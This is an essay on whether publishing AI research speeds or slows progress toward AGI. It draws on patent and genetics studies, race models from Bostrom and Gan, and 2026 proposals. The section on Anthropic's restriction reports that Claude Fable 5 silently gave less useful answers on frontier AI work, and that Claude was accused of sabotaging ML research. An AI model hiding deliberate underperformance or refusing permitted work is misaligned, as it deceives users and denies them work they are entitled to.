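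Libraries had to apply to join, so an ambitious librarian in a growing town might have applied just before local invention began to rise quickly. Patenting in the two groups of areas had followed similar paths before the openings, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Some librarians also said they were attracted by the yearly training trip to Washington, a motive that seems unlikely to predict a rise in patents.

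The second group of studies concerns the timing of disclosure. The United States used to keep a patent application secret until it granted the patent. A 1999 law required most applications filed after 28 November 2000 to become public 18 months after filing, as the patent-law blog Written Description (2018) notes. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that this made inventions public about a year and a half sooner. For the same inventions, they compared American patents with European patents, which the law did not affect.

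After the change, later patents cited American patents more often and sooner. Patents in distant but related areas overlapped more, while very similar patents overlapped less, and inventors abandoned fewer applications. Hegde and colleagues conclude that early publication spread ideas and kept companies from duplicating research. An AI laboratory could similarly avoid repeating a failed experiment by reading a rival's paper about it, even if it never used the rival's methods.

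*Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that companies in the biomedical industry licensed inventions about 10 months sooner after the law took effect. If the applications became public 18 to 24 months sooner, licensing moved up by roughly half that time. *Forced Out of the Closet* points out that the rule affected major inventions the most, because their applications take longest to approve.

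European offices already published applications after 18 months, so anyone who followed them could have read about those inventions before the American law changed. The comparison of European twins may therefore understate the effect of publishing an invention that is secret everywhere. Citations are also an imperfect measure of use, because patent examiners add many of them.

### How often someone else was about to find it

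None of these studies measures how soon other people would have made the original discovery themselves. Research on simultaneous discovery comes closer. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that most discoveries are "multiples", which two or more people make independently. Of the 264 multiples he and Elinor Barber examined, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and the rest had more.

The discoveries came within a year of one another in only about 20% of Merton's examples, and were ten years or more apart in 34%. These dates do not support the common use of his examples as proof that someone else would soon have found any given result.

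A simple model helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose N other groups are looking for a result, each would need T years on average to find it, and success is equally likely at any moment. The average wait until one of them finds it is then:

L = T / N years

If each group would need four years alone, a group with one rival has a lead of four years, with four rivals one year, and with twenty about ten weeks. If all of Merton's discoveries had the same expected gap, and 20% of the gaps were under a year, the expected gap would be 4.5 years and about 11% of the gaps would exceed ten years. The real share was three times that. His collection therefore probably included both discoveries that many people were racing to make and discoveries that almost nobody was looking for, and an average value of L would describe neither kind well.

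Merton's collection is also incomplete in ways that distort the gaps between discoveries. It leaves out discoveries that only one person made. It also misses long gaps where the first discovery became famous, because later scientists already knew about it and couldn't make it independently. But some short gaps are missing too, because a scientist who is a month from finishing may drop the project after reading a rival's paper.

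Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied a field in which teams that lose the race to publish still leave a record. Biologists who work out a protein's shape normally deposit it in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until their paper comes out. If two teams deposit the same protein before either result is public, both must have finished independently. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports more than 1,600 such races between 1999 and 2017.

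The losing teams received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to get into leading journals, but they were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all (Hill and Stein, 2023). In these races, then, the result would almost certainly have come out even if the winner had kept it private, and the winner's paper made it available only slightly sooner.

Hill and Stein's sample is limited to cases in which a rival had already finished. The database gained more than 100,000 structures over the same years, so these races were a small share of the total. The share of contested results was higher than this suggests, because many of the other structures were minor variants of known ones and some had rivals who gave up before depositing anything. Still, most results don't seem to have had a rival close to finishing, even in a crowded field with standard methods.

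The citation penalty also gives a rough estimate of what researchers lose by following Byrnes's rule of keeping an idea private until someone else publishes it. A researcher who has finished the work and comes second loses about a fifth of the citations and is less likely to publish in a leading journal. That loss matters, especially for someone looking for a job, but it is smaller than many scientists fear.

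If the model applies to AI, the effect of publishing depends on how many groups are working on the same problem. Several companies were racing to match o1, and DeepSeek did so in 130 days. Few people thought ULMFiT's approach was worth trying, and it came 26 months after Dai and Le's paper. Researchers can often tell which situation they are in. Their paper probably won't speed up the field much if they worry that a rival will publish first, but it might if their colleagues think the idea is hopeless.

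### What carries over to frontier AI

The extra research in these studies came mostly from outsiders. The mouse agreements mainly brought in scientists who had never used those mice, patent libraries helped people who lived far from Washington, and secrecy orders had no measurable effect on follow-on work for companies inside the wartime research programme. A frontier laboratory is much more like one of those companies than a newcomer, because it has its own researchers working on the same problems and hires people from its rivals. This puts the estimated effect on the date of AGI well below the 20–30% that Williams found, though that figure may be about right for how widely AI research spreads.

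The wealth of AI laboratories has a less certain effect on how much secrecy would delay them. Pharmaceutical companies paid Celera $5–15 million a year for data that they knew would be free within two years, so a restriction that stopped small companies did not necessarily stop them. AI laboratories are richer still, which again lowers the estimate. But they don't sell one another their training methods, so a laboratory has to hire people who know a rival's methods or rediscover them itself. Where neither is easy, secrecy would delay the laboratory more than Celera's terms delayed a drug company.

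Researchers who can't use one gene or method often work on another. Some of the scientists who avoided Celera's genes presumably studied other genes instead, which widened the measured gap between the two groups. If so, the total loss to genetics was smaller than that gap. The same applies to research on mice and to AI, where someone who cannot see how a rival trains its models will improve a different part of the system. This substitution also lowers the estimate.

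The evidence is less clear on how much the most important discoveries depend on openness. Gross found that long secrecy reduced the chance that later inventors would cite a patent once or twice, but he could not detect an effect on the chance of many citations. If important inventions spread despite secrecy, publishing matters less for the frontier. Murray and colleagues found the opposite. After the agreements, citations in the 50 most influential journals rose by 41%, more than citations overall. This disagreement matters more for AI than any of the average effects, because AI depends so heavily on a few results such as the Transformer.

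AI also moves faster than these fields did. The secrecy orders added two and a half years to the wait for a patent, and Celera's terms lasted up to two years, while the methods behind o1 stayed private for a few months. Companies under a secrecy order often could not sell anything, whereas AI companies sell their models, which reveals what the models can do. Both differences shorten the lead that secrecy gives, so publishing has less effect.

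Two other differences raise the estimate. First, each study measured a limited restriction in a field that otherwise stayed open, so researchers still had plenty of public work to use. They would have much less if every AI laboratory and university stopped publishing. Second, better AI now helps researchers do AI research faster, and gene sequences and mice did not help the scientists who studied them in the same way. A contribution that arrives early may therefore lead to further gains that these studies would not measure.

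For a rough idea of the size, suppose broad restrictions cut outside researchers' follow-on work by a quarter, the middle of Williams's range. Suppose also that a quarter of the frontier laboratories' software progress comes from such work, which is only a guess. As software provides about 55% of the growth in effective compute at Lifland's rates, the frontier would slow by:

0.55 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 3.4%

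The delay would then be about 26 days if AGI had been two years away, and a little over four months if it had been ten years away. Unlike the ten days lost to DeepMind's embargo, this delay would keep growing as long as the restrictions lasted, because some of the outside work would never happen. But the restrictions would have to cover the whole field, and Joliot-Curie's refusal showed that one leading group can be enough to prevent that.

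## Proposals to slow the race by publishing more

Companies hurry partly to get ahead of their rivals, and they would gain less by hurrying if they had to share every discovery immediately. More openness might therefore slow AGI down. Most of the estimates so far leave out this effect because they assume that laboratories would work equally hard with or without a given publication. Proposals differ on whether laboratories should share their methods, their finished models, or only news of what those models can do.

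### Bostrom on the leader's margin

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. He expected this to speed up AI in the short run, because software and ideas cost almost nothing to copy and more people would use existing techniques. He thought the gain would be small because so much was already public.

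Over a longer period, openness also affects how much new research people do. A company that has to give its ideas away earns less from them, so a law or norm that made everyone more open could reduce spending on research. But companies would also waste less effort repeating one another's work and negotiating over patents. They would still have reasons to invest, since rivals need time to copy their work and good researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger, but he thought a single laboratory that chose to be more open than its business interests required would probably speed up progress, especially if it shared theory or better development methods.

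He did not think this acceleration mattered much, because he expected modest changes in openness to have only a modest effect on speed. The estimates in earlier sections, mostly days or weeks for a single publication, are consistent with this. He worried more about how openness would affect the race. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so the leader's margin shrinks and more rivals are close behind.

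A laboratory with a small lead may be unable to pause for safety work. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test, with work starting only once the rest of the AI is working. A laboratory with a one-year lead could build it and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind, perhaps letting a less careful team win. The laboratory with the shorter lead would also struggle to use any safeguard that made its AI much slower.

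This is a problem for the last stage of the race. In the 2016 version of the paper, Bostrom notes that ideas released long before then will have spread anyway, so a laboratory might start open and become closed later. But closing later would undo one of the main benefits of openness. Competitors have less reason to put speed before safety if they trust that they will share in the gains from AI even if they lose the race. A laboratory that can stop sharing at any time cannot give them that trust. OpenAI, which had made openness part of its brand when Bostrom was writing, later stopped sharing.

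### Gan's model of the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models mathematically how openness might change the incentive to hurry. The model has three equal laboratories in a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. That endpoint is at or slightly beyond AGI.

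Each laboratory decides what share of its compute to spend on capabilities research. It spends 5% on safety and uses the rest to serve customers. It has two reasons to go faster than the three would choose together:

- **A prize.** One laboratory will become the commercial leader, and arriving early improves its chances.
- **A shared risk.** A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain, but each considers only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

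Going slower usually makes the takeoff safer in this model, because safety researchers learn more before AI reaches each new level. Gan measures danger as a hazard H that adds up over time, so that the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The "value of a month", V, is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces H. Racing laboratories speed up until:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly discount rate, meaning how much less they value a reward that comes a month later. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain.

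A common rule that set one pace for all of them would take the whole industry's danger into account. It would also leave everyone's chance of the prize unchanged. The best such rule therefore stops at:

V = r

Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these values, the racing laboratories stop at V = 8.25%, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. A racing laboratory therefore accepts another month's delay only if that month removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule requires.

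| | Compute spent on capabilities research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The top row is a set of assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. The model's own result is how much longer the same laboratories would take under other conditions. With Gan's numbers, if they spend a share x of their compute on capabilities research, the takeoff lasts T months, where:

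2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 / x)

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule sets x at 0.72%, and the takeoff lasts about 48 months.

### Why immediate publication would remove the hurry

If all three laboratories in Gan's model publish all their capability findings immediately, they work from one shared frontier and reach the end together. A discovery no longer puts any of them ahead, so the term with κ disappears.

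Publishing also stops the shared risk from distorting the laboratories' decisions. When findings are private, a laboratory that speeds up gets all the time it saves but adds only a third of the danger that all three would add by speeding up together. When findings are public, its work is a third of a common effort, so it gets a third of the time saved and adds a third of the danger. This is the same trade-off the whole industry faces, so the laboratories choose V = r, the pace of the common rule, without anyone imposing it.

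The companies slow down because research no longer gives them an advantage. This is an extreme case of the weaker incentive that Bostrom described, and it resembles Dean Ball's argument that open models slow AI by cutting profit margins. The slowdown does not depend on the companies being patient. If they discounted future rewards by 2.75% a month, or about 33% a year, Gan's figures imply that they would spend 3.1% of their compute on research and take about 37 months.

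It does require them to believe that their work is dangerous and that delay makes it safer. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, slowing down would only add months of exposure to risky systems. In that case, even the common rule would not slow anyone. A company whose leaders think the risk is negligible has no reason to slow down either.

The model also leaves out what customers pay and assumes that compute doubles every six months no matter what the laboratories do, which would mean almost 3,000-fold growth over 69 months. Companies would be unlikely to buy so many chips if none of them could gain a lead, so the takeoff might last even longer than Gan calculates.

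### Would laboratories publish everything?

Gan writes that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published. The result is a benchmark for complete and immediate publication, and Gan does not claim that transparency is self-enforcing.

Even a short delay in publishing restores some of the competition. In the model, each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^0.075. Among three otherwise equal laboratories, a six-month head start, the length of DeepMind's embargo, would raise a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 44%.

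Companies have an even stronger incentive to keep research private, because a company that hides its own findings can still read its rivals', and it gains more as they publish more. The leading companies already keep their best methods secret, and even DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or code. A law could require companies to publish everything, but inspectors would not notice that a discovery was missing unless they already knew about it.

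Gan's laboratories are all in one country, so foreign rivals make the problem harder. If American companies published everything and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese companies could use American findings and keep their own secret. American companies could share only with one another, but that would require strict access controls and would no longer be open publication.

Partial openness could easily speed up the takeoff instead. Suppose three laboratories shared their findings but kept racing for other reasons, each spending half its compute on research. If their discoveries never overlapped, each would benefit from three times as much research. Raising x in the formula from 0.5 to 1.5 shortens the takeoff from 18 months to 12.5. To get back to 18 months, each laboratory would have to cut research from half of its compute to a sixth. Real discoveries overlap, so the gain would be smaller,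 but openness slows AI only if it reduces effort by more than it improves results.

Openness may also bring more companies to the frontier. In Gan's model, adding a fourth company to the race shortens the takeoff to less than 15 months, because each company has more rivals who might win. The model can therefore support the conclusion that publishing either slows development or speeds it up, depending on whether publishing ends the race or lets more companies join.

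### Where Bostrom and Gan disagree

Bostrom and Gan both expect shared methods to narrow the gap between laboratories. Gan assumes that they all finish at the same time, so there is no lead to win or defend and no reason to rush. Bostrom assumes that each laboratory still builds its own system with its own chips and data, so one will finish first. Its lead would be small and easy to lose, which makes pausing riskier.

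Bostrom's assumption is closer to how the industry works. Mertens and colleagues found that compute already explains most of the differences between frontier models. If the leading companies published all their methods tomorrow, the differences would probably remain, and the companies could still compete by buying more chips. Gan's result would then also require a limit on compute, which would be a rule shared by the companies rather than an effect of openness.

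### Anthropic's restriction on AI research

Several proposals from 2026 address the narrower question of who may use the best models to build better ones. Anthropic started much of that debate when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026.

Anthropic had restricted how Fable 5 would help people develop frontier language models, for example with pre-training software or AI chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, Anthropic's report on the model and its safeguards. Users would not see the restriction. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by changing the user's prompt, the model's internal activity or a small number of its weights. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

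The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company was worried about speeding up AI development in general, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards. Anthropic said it was unsure how serious these risks were. This applies the argument about accidental acceleration to a product, because a rival could speed up its research by using Claude even if Anthropic published nothing about how Claude works.

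Many researchers objected to the secrecy. Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what its user asks or openly refuse. Anthropic apologised and changed the system within two days. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, now answers restricted requests and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason by default.

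Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped concealing it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this kind of refusal altogether.

Some developers remained suspicious after the hidden safeguards ended. In November, a former Anthropic contractor, Pietro Schirano, accused Claude models of sabotaging machine-learning research, and other developers posted similar complaints. Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage anyone's work. Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026) reports that one researcher had seemed to confirm the accusation, but after he corrected his experiment, the difference fell to 7%, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic has disclosed that it does limit Fable 5.2's ability to speed up AI development, holding it to the level of Claude Opus 5.5.

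### Howard's proposal

Jeremy Howard responded on 10 June, before the restriction became visible. In the thread that Willison reproduced, he offered an "easy solution" for slowing recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else would have access to it. He said the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. He thought Anthropic was doing the opposite by using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering other people's.

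Howard does not want a slowdown and would rather spread the technology. He was telling companies that say they want a slowdown what he thinks they should do.

The frontier could still advance under his rule. Another laboratory could use the top model to build a better one, and would then have to stop using that better model for research while a third laboratory used it to build the next. If the runner-up were two months behind, the frontier might stall for up to two months before the runner-up took the lead. The original leader could also continue its research with its previous model or a rival's.

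The proposal would therefore do more to narrow the leader's margin than to delay AGI. Bostrom's analysis suggests a narrower margin would make it harder for a careful leader to pause. Gan's model also gives little support for restraint by one company. If one of the three laboratories slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three would bring.

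Howard's rule looks better as a way to spread power, since a company could not use its best model to pull further ahead. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, also wants to spread power. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he proposes a large open research institution with enough compute to work at the frontier. He hopes that having less money than the big companies would push its researchers towards new architectures. If they succeeded and published, those companies could use the results, as OpenAI used ULMFiT and the Transformer. His plan might therefore spread AI more widely and bring AGI sooner.

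### Patel's rule on public release

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes requiring companies to make a model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it to help develop a more capable one. He would add this requirement to a law suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would make a laboratory wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model this way.

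Patel expects companies to keep their best models to themselves otherwise. Releasing a model takes work on safeguards, legal questions and features, which its developers don't need to do to use it for AI research. As self-improvement speeds up, a company may see this work as a distraction. Patel also thinks that a public release would warn governments and citizens about what is coming and help researchers find alignment problems.

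The length of the delay depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose a laboratory works at twice its normal speed with the new model and at one and a half times its normal speed with the old one. In 90 days with the old model, it does what it could have done in 67.5 days with the new one, so the rule delays it by about three weeks. The delay recurs with each new model, so four generations would take about three months longer. The rule could therefore slow progress more than withholding a paper, whose effect usually ends when someone else makes the same discovery.

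Most of that delay comes from the waiting period, though, and Amodei's version would produce it without a public release. The release itself could help rivals, who would learn sooner what is possible and could train on the model's answers. Patel would let companies make released models refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use them to get ahead during the wait. This fits Anthropic's visible restriction but conflicts with Howard's proposal, which would give everyone else the top model for that research.

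Some people object that the best models are already too dangerous to release, because a determined user might get one to help make a biological weapon. Patel replies that a company whose safeguards are that weak should not trust the model to build its successor. This reply is strong if the worry is that the model itself is untrustworthy, but weaker if the worry is malicious users, since a model could be safe for a company's own researchers to use and still be dangerous if released to the public.

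### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used to oppose openness for much the same reason as Bostrom. He thought it would cause an intense race, which someone would win by neglecting safety. In the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he explains that he changed his mind because he now thinks most of that race is happening anyway. If rivals are already going almost as fast as they can, announcing a new achievement will not speed them up much. He also expects the Chinese government to learn about secret projects through spying. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

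Kokotajlo is now more afraid that a few dozen people inside a company will decide in secret whether a superhuman AI is safe. He guessed that companies typically have a new frontier capability for three to nine months before they announce it, and he expects that gap to grow. He wants them to do the following:

- publish the scores of their best internal models
- give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those models
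- publish a "safety case", which explains why they believe they are not endangering the public
- let employees criticise that safety case openly.

Companies would keep the weights secret and would not have to publish their training methods. But rivals can gain a lot from news alone, as Google and DeepMind probably did from GPT-3's success. In the 2016 version of his paper, Bostrom also cites a simple model of an AI race in which knowing rivals' capabilities makes everyone less safe, even if the competitors learn nothing about one another's methods.

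Kokotajlo's answer is convincing for news of another larger model, but less so for a surprise such as o1. If OpenAI had published o1's scores three months earlier, DeepSeek and others might have started their own versions up to three months earlier. The direct effect would have been a smaller lead for OpenAI. AGI would have come sooner only if its rivals then found something new or OpenAI hurried in response.

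The benefit could be much larger than that harm. Kokotajlo thinks his measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to studying the latest models and the arguments that they are safe. Safety researchers would gain access to the systems they most need to study, and rivals would get only part of what they need to copy those systems.

### Total research transparency in Plan A

The AI Futures Project went much further in July 2026 with *Plan A*, its recommendations for how the United States should handle superintelligence. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the plan as an arms-control agreement under which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, so that each could take the time it needed without fearing that the other would race ahead.

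Under the plan, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher could see, including training code and the designs of new models. Anyone could also run any experiment that a company's researchers could run. The weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, and customers' data would stay private. If one of the two countries objected to something the other was doing, they could agree to ban it.

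Ajeya Cotra has seen how hard it is to regulate AI companies without this information. She works at METR, which published a report on the risk that AI companies will lose control of their systems. For the report, her team had to show in advance that each question was relevant to that risk, so it could not ask companies to describe their training in detail. Company lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of them. With full transparency, outsiders could notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and a motive to complain, could report a broken rule immediately.

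In theory, Plan A deals with all three of Gan's caveats. It allows no delay and no private research, and it includes America's main foreign rival. But the slowdown would come mainly from the limits the two governments agreed on, which are close to Gan's common rule. Transparency would let each side check that the other was keeping to those limits.

Cotra calls the idea "a very tall order". Companies would lose enormously valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects governments will have to rely on independent auditors with more limited access.

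The plan would also be hard to reverse. If the agreement collapsed after a year, both countries would keep what they had learned from each other. They would go back to racing with better methods and almost no lead on either side, which is the situation Bostrom feared. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on compute limits and how to enforce them before opening the research.
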